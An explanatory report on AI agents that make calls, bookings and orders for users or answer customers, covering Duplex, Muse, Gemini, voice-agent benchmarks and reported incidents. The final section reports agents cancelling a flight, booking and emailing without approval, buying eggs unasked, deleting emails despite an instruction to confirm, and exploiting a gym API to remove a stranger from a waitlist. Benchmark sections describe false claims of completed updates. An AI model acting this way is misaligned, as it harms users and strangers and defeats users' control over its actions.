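# AI agents that phone, order and answer customers: their reliability and their costs to other people

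## What are these agents, and what happens when one makes a call?

A personal agent is an AI system that deals with businesses, offices or strangers on behalf of an individual user. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only answers the person typing to it, a personal agent can also phone a hair salon, place an order in a web shop or send an email. Companies use support agents, which are AI systems that answer the public by phone or chat, alongside human support staff or instead of them. Both kinds of agent are large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce language) that can operate tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a phone line.

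A personal agent's call involves three parties. The user gives the agent its task. The agent provider, a company such as Meta, Google or OpenAI, builds and runs the agent and decides what it may do. The recipient is the person or organisation outside the user's side that receives the call, booking, order or message. The user and the provider have an agreement with each other, and both expect to gain by it. The user saves time, and the provider collects a subscription or a cut of the transactions. Mark Zuckerberg plans to take a cut with Meta's agent Muse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The recipient usually hasn't agreed to anything. A restaurant may gain a customer from the call, but its staff find out what kind of caller they have only after picking up.

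A support agent reverses these positions, because the organisation has chosen to use the machine and the member of the public who rings for help has not.

### One restaurant booking, step by step

Suppose a user wants a table for four on Friday evening. Products differ in detail, but a phone booking goes roughly as follows.

The user types or speaks the request, with the size of the party and a preferred time. Google says on its help page for businesses that receive its automated calls that it confirms such details with the customer before calling. This is the user's best chance to shape the outcome, because the agent will have to settle anything the request leaves open during the call, while a host waits. That might include the latest acceptable time or whether a seat at the bar would do.

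Next the agent looks for a way to reach the restaurant, and it may not need to phone. Fortune (2019) reported that Google's early calling system, then spreading across the United States, checked online booking partners first and phoned only if they had no suitable slot. To phone, the agent needs a number. Google has its own business listings in Search and Maps. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse works on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in Meta's data centres, with a browser that the user can watch. Muse can therefore look up a number on the web.

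Depending on the settings, the agent may have to get the user's approval at a confirmation step before it dials. Bland, a company that sells phone service for AI agents, tells Muse users in its documentation that a permission can cover one task, one site or future actions generally. If a user has given the general permission, the agent may not ask again.

Then the agent dials, works through any recorded menu and waits on hold. The caller ID the restaurant sees varies. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google's Call for Me, a calling feature on Pixel phones, uses the user's own number. The call therefore looks like one from any private customer.

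Each time the host speaks, the agent's speech recognition software converts the words into text, a model works out a reply, and speech synthesis software converts the reply into sound. According to ITPro's *A look at Duplex, Google's creepy AI chatbot*, the model in Google's early system used the recognised words, features of the audio, the history of the conversation and the parameters of the task (here, the day, the hour and the number of guests). A simple voice system waits for a silence before it answers, so it may talk over a host who has only paused to look at the reservation book. A full-duplex voice agent can listen and speak at the same time, as people do on the phone, so it can stop when the host cuts in.

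Now suppose the host has nothing at half past seven but can offer six o'clock or a quarter to nine. The agent has to accept one, decline both or promise to ring back. It can use other services the user has connected, such as a calendar. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*, recounts an example from Josh Woodward, a vice president at Google Labs. Woodward described asking Gemini, Google's assistant, to arrange a service for a minivan, and it called two dealerships and found an appointment that fitted Woodward's online calendar. The provider keeps some decisions from the agent. Call for Me cannot complete a payment or share health information, according to Chen (2026), in *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling*, so the user has to step in for those. If a restaurant wanted a card number as a deposit, the call would stall unless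 the user was there to take over.

After the call, the agent reports back to the user. A Muse user gets a transcript and a summary. Google sends answers about prices and stock by email or text message. By then the restaurant has already recorded the booking. If the agent misheard the day, a careful user can find the error in the transcript, but correcting it takes a second call, so the restaurant handles the same booking twice.

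Users have more power to intervene during a call than they did in the first version. TechRadar's *Android user?*, written when Google first showed its system in 2018, noted that users would not hear the call and would only get a notification once the agent had made the booking. Call for Me shows a live transcript and lets the user join at any point. This helps only users who are watching, and the product's appeal is that they don't have to watch. Users who join also can't take back anything the host has already heard.

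### Google Duplex

The best-known early agent of this kind is Google Duplex, which Google presented at its developer conference in May 2018. On stage, Google's assistant phoned a real salon and booked an appointment in a natural-sounding voice. Google Research's *Google Duplex* says the system can converse naturally only in domains in which it has been deeply trained, such as booking haircuts, and "cannot carry out general conversations".

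The voice drew more attention than the bookings. Duplex put in pauses and "uh-huhs", which TechRadar's writer took as a way to make the recipient believe a human was calling. Google said a natural sound would make the conversation comfortable. The two explanations are hard to separate, since such a voice may put people at ease partly because they take it for a person. ITPro used the word "creepy" in its headline, and MacRumors (2019) recalled questions about the ethics of having a machine phone a real person. Google's own post had said that transparency mattered and that the company wanted to be clear about "the intent of the call". It left the method open to experiment, and stating the intent of a call does not by itself tell the recipient that the caller is a machine.

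By March 2019 Duplex worked on Pixel phones in 43 states. Google told Fortune it was holding back in the other seven out of respect for local and state laws. Google has since removed Kentucky and Texas from the exceptions, and its help page now lists five: Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska.

In 2019, people still made some of Duplex's calls. Reporters at the New York Times started four restaurant bookings through the service, and human callers made three of them from beginning to end. Google said it used a person for one of these, at a Thai restaurant, because it had too little information to know whether the restaurant took reservations. Software handled the fourth booking by itself. That call went very well, and the waiter who answered compared the voice to a real person's. Four calls are far too few to estimate how often people made the calls, but they show that someone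 who asked Duplex for a table in 2019 could not assume that software would make the call.

Google's later post *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, published after the start of the pandemic, reports more than a million completed bookings. That figure doesn't measure how many calls ran without human help. Google tells businesses that a live supervisor monitors the calls it makes to check their opening hours or stock for its own listings.

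Over the following years, Duplex took on more tasks. By 2024 these included making general appointments and checking restaurant waiting times, according to Android Authority's *What is Google Duplex and how do you use it?* (2024). In 2025 Google combined Duplex with its Gemini language model and added a button to its search engine that let users have AI phone dry cleaners, car workshops and pet groomers to check prices. AINews reported that these calls opened with an announcement that an AI assistant was calling from Google. Google then added calls to local shops about products such as toys and electronics (Google, 2025). Home repair and beauty followed in 2026, according to Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026). On 20 November 2026, Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* announced that Duplex's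 abilities were now part of Tasks in Gemini, Google's general-purpose personal agent.

### The services in late 2026

Meta launched Muse in September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Phone calls were in limited testing at first. On 12 November, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) reported that any paying subscriber in the United States could now have Muse call American businesses, including restaurants, insurers and cable companies. Canadians cannot use the feature (Qureshi, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI Can Now Make Phone Calls for You*). The free tier does not include calls. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the subscriptions help cover the cost of computing for heavy users.

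*UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* (Kowalski, 2026), citing Meta's help page, reports that each Muse subscriber is limited to 20 calls a day. This doesn't limit how many calls a restaurant receives, because many subscribers may ring the same one on the same evening. Google, by contrast, says it limits how often it calls a business for the same information and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning.

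It is less certain whether Muse always introduces itself as an AI. One Meta employee who had it call an insurance company complained that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI". The insurer's staff learned that the caller was an AI, but the quote doesn't show whether Muse announced it or they asked. Katie Paul of Reuters quoted the employee in a story that KSL ran as *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*.

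The same story revealed that Meta, like Google before it, had used people to make some of the calls. In mid-September the company gave half its employees a version of Muse that could pass a request to a call-centre contractor, who then made the call. A Meta vice president wrote that human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time in some tests, compared with an unspecified "lower percentage" for the AI. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an employee's account of a tester who learned only afterwards that a human had made the call and was uneasy about the information already shared. In this case the user, rather than the recipient, did not know whether a person or a machine was speaking. After such complaints the vice president conceded that starting without proper disclosure "was a miss", and Meta withdrew the feature for the time being.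 A decade earlier, when Meta was still called Facebook, it had a digital assistant named M, and press reports later estimated that humans carried out about 70% of its tasks.

Muse topped the American download charts in its first two weeks, and the market research firm Sensor Tower counted more than 2.5 million downloads in that time, KSL reported. The download count does not measure how many people use Muse to make phone calls, and that number must be much smaller because calling requires a paid plan.

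Google offers calling in several forms. Calls started from Search and Maps are free, and those about bookings, waiting times and prices reach only businesses in the United States, outside the five excepted states. Call for Me launched on 24 September for American owners of the Pixel 11 phone with a paid Gemini subscription, and reached the Pixel 10 in November. *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026) cites a support document that lists checking opening hours, asking about stock and getting quotes among the feature's errands. The newest form, Tasks in Gemini, gained the ability to call businesses on 17 November. Google also made Tasks free that day in the United States, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India, though its phone calls may not work in all six countries. Users can set a budget, and Gemini must get human approval before it gives out payment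 or private account details. Woodward said Gemini disclosed that it was an AI on the calls to the car dealerships.

Instinct, a startup, makes an agent for personal errands that users reach by text message. The agent places phone calls through a service named Concierge. Its terms are less clear. Sacra's *Hybrid Pricing for Consumer Agents*, an investor research report, treats Instinct as an example of flat-rate pricing and warns that this is risky because a single request can set off dozens of model calls, browser sessions and retries that the company has to pay for.

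OpenAI's Dots, introduced in late September, works mainly in writing. An early tester, the journalist Casey Newton, had it decline a radio invitation that clashed with another appointment and answer a bookkeeper's questions, so it too contacts other people, though in these cases not by phone. *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Dots has been open since 2 December to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* confirms that this applies worldwide. In one of the company's examples, an agent notices a price cut on a television the user has just bought and starts a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge's comparison of assistants that could place phone calls in mid-November does not include Dots.

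| Service | Price | Whom it may phone | Limit on calls | Says it is an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | $20 or $100 a month for calling | US businesses | 20 a day, according to Kowalski | Has come out in some calls; general rule unclear |
| Google Search and Maps | Free | US businesses, except in five states | Limits repeat calls for the same information | Yes |
| Gemini Call for Me | Paid Gemini subscription and a recent Pixel phone | Businesses, for users in the US | Unclear | Unclear |
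| Tasks in Gemini | Free in six countries | Businesses; countries for calling unclear | Unclear | Yes, by Woodward's account |
| Instinct | Apparently a flat rate; amount unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Dots | From $20 a month | No calling feature in Keverenge's comparison | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A provider's limits don't apply to every call its agent can start. A Muse user can add Bland's phone service, which has its own limits: American and Canadian numbers only, one call at a time, up to an hour per outgoing call, and up to 100 text messages a day. Anthropic's Claude also makes calls through outside services.

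These calls may not always be limited to businesses. Grok Bot, a rival agent, already calls private individuals who have consented to it. *Forget booking restaurant reservations* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports signs that Google may extend Call for Me to a user's friends and family. Gemini would call them to pass on news, or to ask a question and bring back the answer.

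## How often do they complete a task correctly?

The Meta vice president who compared Muse with human callers gave no exact figure for the AI. Most public evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers run on many systems and score in the same way. Nearly all of these test support agents, so they measure personal agents only indirectly, through skills both kinds need, such as understanding a name spelled aloud or keeping track of several requests.

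### How τ-bench tests an agent

Many later tests build on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates two businesses, an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can read and change these records only through tools, small programs that each do one job, such as returning an item. It also gets a written policy. For example, the shop allows only one exchange per delivered order, so the agent must find out every item the customer wants to exchange before it uses the exchange tool. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see.

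In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, Davis prefers whichever saves more money but wants to know how much each would save. To complete the task correctly, the agent must process the return, make no other change to the records, and mention both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

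When the chat ends, a program compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for the required facts. The agent scores 1 if the databases match and the messages contain all the facts, and 0 otherwise, so an agent that gets three changes out of four right scores 0. The conversation can take any course.

This check is easy to run and requires little judgment, but it misses some faults. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the policy and still pass. The answer keys can also be wrong. Princeton's results page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answers and contradictory policies. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, also sells support agents. The benchmark's March 2026 edition, announced in Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, includes corrections from outside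 users.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly in a single attempt, usually averaged over several runs. Yao and colleagues added Pass^k, the probability that the agent completes the same task correctly in all k attempts.

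To estimate it, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out how likely it is that k runs, drawn at random from the n, were all successes:

Pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c,k) / C(n,k)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones. If an agent passes a task in three runs out of five, one of the ten possible sets of three runs contains only successes, so the task contributes 1/10 to Pass^3. A task with fewer than three successes contributes zero.

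Two agents can have the same Pass@1 of 50% but different Pass^3 scores. If the first has an independent 50% chance of passing on every attempt at every task, its Pass^3 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the second always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half, its Pass^3 is 0.5, because each task contributes either 1 or 0.

The formula gives the same result for the first agent. Suppose it runs 32 tasks five times each, and its successes exactly match the average pattern for coin tosses. Ten tasks have three successes and contribute 0.1 each, five have four successes and contribute 0.4 each, and one has five successes and contributes 1. The remaining sixteen contribute nothing. The sum is 4, which divided by 32 is 0.125.

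Users of the second agent can learn which errands to do themselves, while users of the first have to check every result. But the first agent gains more from retrying. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts, a measure called Pass@3, is 87.5%, against 50% for the second. In a test, a retry uses only computing time, but on the phone it may mean another call to the same restaurant.

Real agents fall between the two. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but just under 25% in all of eight attempts. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have passed only about 2% all eight times, so it must have handled some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also uses τ-bench to study consistency, partly because its long dialogues show how errors accumulate.

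### Agents that work in writing

GPT-4o's scores are now out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85% in text conversations on a later version of the benchmark, which has 278 tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Sierra reports about the same score for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

These tasks are easier in one respect, because the agent receives the whole policy at the start. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) tested agents without that help. Their imaginary bank spreads its rules over roughly 700 linked documents, and the agent has to find the relevant ones while it talks to the customer. *Learning on the Job* (2026) puts the best published success rates on these banking tasks at around 25% for a single attempt. When the needed documents were placed directly in the model's instructions, the best score rose only to about 40%, so finding the right documents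 was only part of the difficulty.

In a later post that discusses Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra wrote that about 63 percentage points of room for improvement remained, which puts the best score near 37%. All of these figures probably understate what the best text agents can do now, because they come from models older than GPT-6 Astra.

The τ-bench agents use tools made for the task, so they don't face pop-ups or page layouts they could misread. These results therefore don't measure how well an agent can use a web shop in a browser, as Muse does. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers more of what a personal agent does, including searching, booking, changing and cancelling across several services, but it also gives the agent purpose-built tools.

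### The same tasks by phone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested full-duplex voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on those 278 tasks. The tasks, tools and policies stayed the same, so the results show how much worse an agent performs when it has to listen and speak. A text model wrote the caller's lines and speech software read them aloud. In the clean condition, callers had American accents, didn't interrupt and spoke over a clear phone line. In the realistic condition, the researchers added other accents, street noise, barking dogs, audio dropouts, coughs, interruptions and remarks to someone else in the room.

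| | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in writing | 85% | 85% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% |
| Google | 31% | 26% |

*Share of the 278 tasks completed in one attempt. GPT-5 worked in writing, so audio did not affect it.*

xAI's voice agent scored 34 points lower on clean audio than GPT-5 did in text, and realistic conditions, including noise, lowered its score by about another 12 points. Mishearing explains part of the 34-point gap, but having less time to reason may explain more. GPT-5 can reason silently before it writes, while a voice agent has to answer within a second or so. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason in this way, scored 54%, only three points above the best voice agent.

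Later results support this explanation. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30% for an August 2025 model to 67% for an April 2026 model. The biggest jump, 29 points in about two months, came with Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, an xAI voice model that does reason before it answers.

The 67% needs some caution, however. According to BestHub's *First End-to-End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, the same model scored 52.1% when Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran it on 278 τ-Voice tasks. A tester's setup can evidently change a model's score as much as a new generation of models does.

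Ray and colleagues added features of realistic audio to the shop tasks one at a time to measure how much each lowered scores. Accents lowered them by 10 points on average, realistic turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. The effect of accents varied widely, lowering xAI's score by 18 points and Google's by only one. The agents also made different mistakes on realistic calls. xAI's interrupted callers in 84% of turns, and Google's left nearly a third of turns without a reply. OpenAI's always replied, but it usually also reacted to coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks meant for someone else.

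Two people then reviewed 91 failed calls to find the first serious error in each. They attributed it to the agent in 79% of the calls that had failed on clean audio and 90% of those that had failed only on realistic audio, and to the simulated caller in the rest. The most common obstacle was verifying the caller's identity. Agents wrote down names and email addresses incorrectly even when the caller spelled them out, and they could do nothing else without the right record. Other agents heard correctly but reasoned badly, or forgot the second half of a request. One told the caller it had updated a shipping address when it had not.

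### EVA-Bench and the misheard code

A voice agent can update the database correctly and still read out the wrong confirmation code, and the caller has no way to notice. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) therefore passes an agent on accuracy only if it leaves the database exactly right, stays faithful to the policy and the facts, and pronounces names, codes and amounts correctly. Language models score the last two criteria, and in a check their scores agreed with human ratings about as well as the human raters agreed with each other.

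The test has 213 scenarios, set at an airline, in a healthcare employer's personnel department and at an IT help desk. Twelve systems attempted each scenario five times. The best system on accuracy, a chain of separate programs with GPT-5.4 in the middle, passed 50% of its attempts (Pass@1). It passed at least once in 81% of scenarios, but its chance of passing all five times was 22%. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the highest chance of passing all five times, at 28%.

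Even these consistency figures are somewhat too high, because Bogavelli and colleagues raise each scenario's success rate to the fifth power instead of using the formula above. On average, this method overstates consistency when the number of runs is small. For example, a scenario with four successes in five runs contributes about 0.33 to Pass^5, while the τ-bench formula gives it zero.

Chained systems first turn speech into text, and errors at that step hurt their results most. The better a system transcribed names, dates and codes, the more tasks it completed, with a correlation of 0.93 across the seven chained systems. Their task completion fell by 10 points on average when callers had French accents, and by 19 when there was also coffee-shop noise. Models that process sound directly lost no more than 5 points on average, even with both.

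That result seems at odds with τ-Voice, where accents lowered the same GPT-Realtime-1.5 model's score on the shop tasks by 11 points. This could be because EVA-Bench used a single accent and changed nothing else about the caller, while τ-Voice changed the caller's personality along with the accent. Both used synthetic voices, so neither shows how well an agent serves people who really have those accents.

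The accurate chained systems were also slow. The three best took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to look something up. No system had pass rates above 50% for both accuracy and experience, which covers timing, brevity and steady progress.

### DuplexWorld

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, August 2026) tried to cover more of what happens on a phone line. Five of its six settings are company lines in banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and logistics. The caller has already failed to solve the problem through self-service, and the agent must look up the rules itself and may not pass the call to anyone else. Some callers make a single simple request. Others ask for something the agent has to refuse, change their minds after it has begun to act, or put the call on hold and come back. In the sixth, Pathfinding, the agent talks a pedestrian through a city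 grid. It has a map and the walker's rough position but does not know which way the walker is facing.

Five commercial voice models each ran 144 scenarios five times on a realistic phone line. Additional Pathfinding runs on a clean line brought the total to 3,825 conversations. The scores below are averages across the six settings on the realistic line.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 (xAI) | 0.490 | roughly half its Pass@1 |
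| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (OpenAI) | 0.433 | 0.212 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live (Google) | 0.398 | 0.165 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini (OpenAI) | 0.188 | 0.056 |
| Nova 2 Sonic (Amazon) | 0.011 | close to zero |

The best model thus failed slightly more often than it succeeded. Reliability fell quickly over repeated attempts. If GPT-Realtime-2.1 had had the same 43.3% chance of success in every scenario, its Pass^3 would have been about 0.08. It was 0.212, so the model could complete some scenarios dependably. Subject matter explains part of this, since the model's Pass@1 ranged from 0.200 in banking to 0.674 in travel.

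On the company lines, four of the models made more tool calls than the task needed in 50% to 83% of conversations. The excess was greatest in travel, where the right course was often to correct the caller or refuse, and change nothing. An extra cancellation can do much more harm than an extra lookup (the next section covers actions that nobody requested). Nova 2 Sonic, by contrast, did too little in most of its conversations. It was the best at ignoring background distractions and took turns respectably, so a caller might have found it pleasant to talk to even though it got almost nothing done.

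How natural a model sounded was also a poor guide to how many tasks it completed. The two OpenAI models had the most natural voices on two of the three automatic ratings, but the larger one completed more than twice as many tasks as the smaller. Mishearing was a basic problem for all five models. Across the company lines, they got about 17% of spoken credentials wrong. GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the lowest error rate, at 10.4%.

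In Pathfinding, nearly half the conversations reached the limit of twenty simulated minutes, so some low scores there reflect slowness more than wrong directions. Text agents also find it hard to guide people. Bhosale and colleagues cite an earlier edition of τ-bench in which Pass@1 fell by 18 to 25 points when the agent had to guide a customer through steps instead of acting alone.

### Several requests and a television

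The newest of these tests includes two voice models that the others don't, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* says that the model can pass reasoning and tool use to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra while it keeps talking. This addresses the weakness that τ-Voice exposed.

In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen voice systems on 100 calls to a fictional electricity company. Each caller made two to four requests, for example to explain a bill, take a payment and switch on paperless billing. Grok Voice handled 44.7% of calls fully correctly, followed by Gemini 3.8 Live with 40.1% and GPT-Live-1 with 39.2%, though the margins of error overlap. The weakest system scored 17.3%.

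These calls were harder than typical ones because the researchers deliberately picked hard combinations. In their preparatory runs, a reference agent passed 94 of 112 calls with a single request. Their earlier test, *VAmoS Bench* (2026), grades each agent's words and actions together on credit-card calls. The best system completed 71% of those calls, most of which contained one request. In the electricity test, success fell from 56% with two requests to 24% with four, although the longer calls also differed in other ways.

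Background speech lowered the completion rate more than street noise did. Across all systems, the agents completed 38.7% of calls on a quiet line and 41.4% with street noise, but only 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television on. Some agents mistook the television for the caller and answered it, while others broke off their own replies. Settings explain part of the drop, since two of the fourteen systems ran with noise reduction switched off, but it is common for a household to have a television on.

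In 99% of calls, the agents followed the rule against opening an account before the caller had passed the identity check. But they made all the required changes to the account, and no others, in only 55% of calls. Callers often did not know that a call had failed. The simulated caller considered the matter settled in 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those had failed. An agent might say that it had recorded a payment, and the caller could not see whether it had.

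| Test | Tasks | Best Pass@1 | Newest voice models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Voice, March 2026 | 278 | 51% clean, 38% realistic; later 67% | GPT-Realtime-1.5; Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in the update |
| EVA-Bench, May 2026 | 213 | 50% on accuracy | GPT-Realtime-1.5, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live |
| DuplexWorld, August 2026 | 144 | 49% | GPT-Realtime-2.1 |
| VAmoS Energy, September 2026 | 100 | 45% | GPT-Live-1, Gemini 3.8 Live |

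The scores in the table fall during 2026 because the later tests are harder, not because voice agents got worse. On τ-Voice, the one test that stayed the same, the best score more than doubled in eight months.

### How far simulated callers can be trusted

All the callers in these four tests were simulated. This makes it possible to repeat thousands of calls under the same conditions, but simulated callers also make mistakes. When Bogavelli and colleagues checked four systems, they had to rerun 12% of trials, almost always because the simulated caller had strayed from its instructions. Meyer and colleagues discarded 402 of their 4,200 calls, 305 of them for the same reason.

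Simulated callers also differ from people in ways that could make the scores too high or too low. Ray and colleagues describe theirs as more patient than real users, with a perfect memory, so real calls might go worse. But a person who hears something odd may ask about it, which could correct an error that a simulated caller would let pass. Only results from actual support lines, which a later section covers, can show which effect is larger. The headline scores also lack a comparison with human support staff on the same tasks, who would not score 100% either.

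### Agents that place the call

Few tests cover agents that make calls. *VoiceAgentEval* (2025) tests outbound business calls, with 30 kinds of scenario in six categories, and scores how well the agent follows the required steps and how well it converses. In these calls a company rings people for its own purposes, whereas a personal agent works for one user and has to deal with whatever procedure the other side follows.

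Meituan, a Chinese app for food delivery and other local services, has an outbound-call agent whose work is closer to an errand. The agent is part of a larger system that deals with customers, shops and delivery riders. In *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (2025), Meituan's LongCat Interaction Team reports that one measure of user satisfaction rose by about 25% with the new system. That figure covers the whole system, and user satisfaction doesn't prove that a booking was correct. Pine, which sells a personal agent that phones companies for its users, advertises a "93% negotiation success rate" without explaining what counts as a success or which cases it turned down.

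The support-line scores are hard to apply to restaurant bookings. Agents should do better in some respects, because a booking is usually a single request and the agent already has the user's name in writing, which avoids the spelling problems that blocked many calls in τ-Voice. But background noise is worse, because the host often answers in a room full of people talking. The agent also cannot see the reservation book, so it has to take the host's word that the table is booked, much like the callers in the electricity test who hung up satisfied although their payment had not gone through.

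Those callers also provide a small, unintended test of how well AI agents make calls. Meyer and colleagues used a Google voice model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, to play the callers and gave it a list of requests, the facts it needed and the conditions for saying yes, much as a user would instruct a personal agent. The researchers discarded 305 calls, about 7% of the total, in which the caller had skipped a request, supplied a figure it should have asked for, hung up while waiting or otherwise failed to follow its instructions. The true share may be higher, because they did not examine every call in detail.

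## Why do agents take actions nobody asked for?

An agent that goes beyond a request can spend the user's money, cancel something the user needed or take something from a stranger, whereas a user whose request is skipped can usually still get the job done some other way. Voice agents often took unneeded steps in DuplexWorld's simulated calls. The cases from real use come mostly from people who posted about them or told a journalist, so they show how such mistakes happen but can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

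An agent works in a loop. The model receives the request and the results so far, then writes either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a click or a command to send an email. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model writes the next step. The model writes a short piece of text whether it is looking up a booking or cancelling it, and both actions take effect at once unless the provider's software treats them differently.

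### A question treated as an order

An Instinct user wrote on X that they had asked the agent for a flight's cancellation terms and it had cancelled the flight. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) links to the post and to an article in The Atlantic on Instinct's early record. The story comes from that one user's account.

The model may have mistaken the question for an instruction. It may also have understood the question but gone a step too far while looking up the answer. Direct Message News describes the agent as trying to display the terms and completing the cancellation before it had shown the cost, and some booking sites reveal the exact refund only after the customer has started to cancel. Pausing before the final step would have prevented the cancellation in either case, while better language understanding would have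 helped only in the first.

The agent mistakenly sent the airline a cancellation, and the airline had little reason to doubt one from its own customer. Whether the user could get the seat back would depend on the fare rules and on whether someone else had bought it. A chatbot that misread the same question would have uselessly explained how to cancel, and the user would have asked again.

### Acting without approval

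A man in Los Angeles posted that Instinct had booked a restaurant table without his authorisation and that he had to pay a $200 fee. This is also one user's account. Direct Message News calls the charge a no-show fee in its headline and a cancellation fee in the text. The difference matters to the restaurant because it may still fill a cancelled table, whereas it holds a table empty for a no-show.

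It isn't clear why Instinct made the booking. Its terms of service let the agent enter into "agreements, commitments, or transactions" that bind the user, according to Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table*. A booking can therefore come as a complete surprise to users although they have accepted terms that allow it. (A later section covers who is answerable for such acts.)

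Katie Jacobs Stanton, who founded the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, wrote in August 2026 that the Instinct agent had sent an "innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". She told the agent that it had broken her trust, and she disconnected her email. Only Stanton has described the incident, and her post doesn't say who received the message. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) points out that a user can still correct a draft, but once an email is sent, the recipient has already seen it under the user's name. The only remedy is a second email, which the recipient also has to read.

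The best-documented unapproved purchase is an older one, from February 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, was testing Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked in a web browser, for the Washington Post. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart, for $31.43 including charges, without asking him. Fowler had asked only for a search, so the case resembles the cancelled flight. But the evidence here is stronger than one customer's complaint, because OpenAI had designed Operator to get the user's approval before a purchase and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

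A user's own instruction to ask first can also fail. TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready* describes a February 2026 incident with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a person's accounts. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had told it to "confirm before acting", but it deleted hundreds of her emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Yue later wrote on X that the agent had probably lost her instruction when the large inbox made it condense its earlier conversation to save space. A program that blocks deletions until the user presses a button doesn't depend on the model retaining an instruction from the conversation.

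### Getting past a barrier

In the gym-class case, the agent had a proper task and ran into a limit. ABC News in Australia reported on 10 August 2026 that a man named only as Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, had asked his agent to book him into popular classes. The agent was OpenClaw, running Anthropic's model Opus 4.6, according to Willison (2026). It used the gym's API, the interface through which other programs send requests to the booking system, and found that it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed.

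Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the API did not check who was cancelling a booking. "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1," it wrote, adding that Andrew had already moved up to third.

He told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains why. The booking system checked a program's authority and blocked it from making a reservation or joining a waiting list for another customer, but it didn't check cancellations. The agent could therefore remove the stranger but not put them back. If they rejoined, they would start at the end of the list, and nobody appears to have told them what had happened.

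Accounts differ on whether Andrew's question prompted the removal. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asks first and the agent acts afterwards. If so, the security researcher Florian Roth has a point that Andrew asked for a place that no legitimate function of the site could give him. But The Next Web, citing ABC's report, says the agent had removed the stranger before Andrew asked. The ABC passage in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) fits both versions, because it gives the order of the messages but not the time of the cancellation. If the removal came first, the agent was testing what it could do on a real person's booking, and Andrew only found out by asking. He did not agree to the removal in either version.

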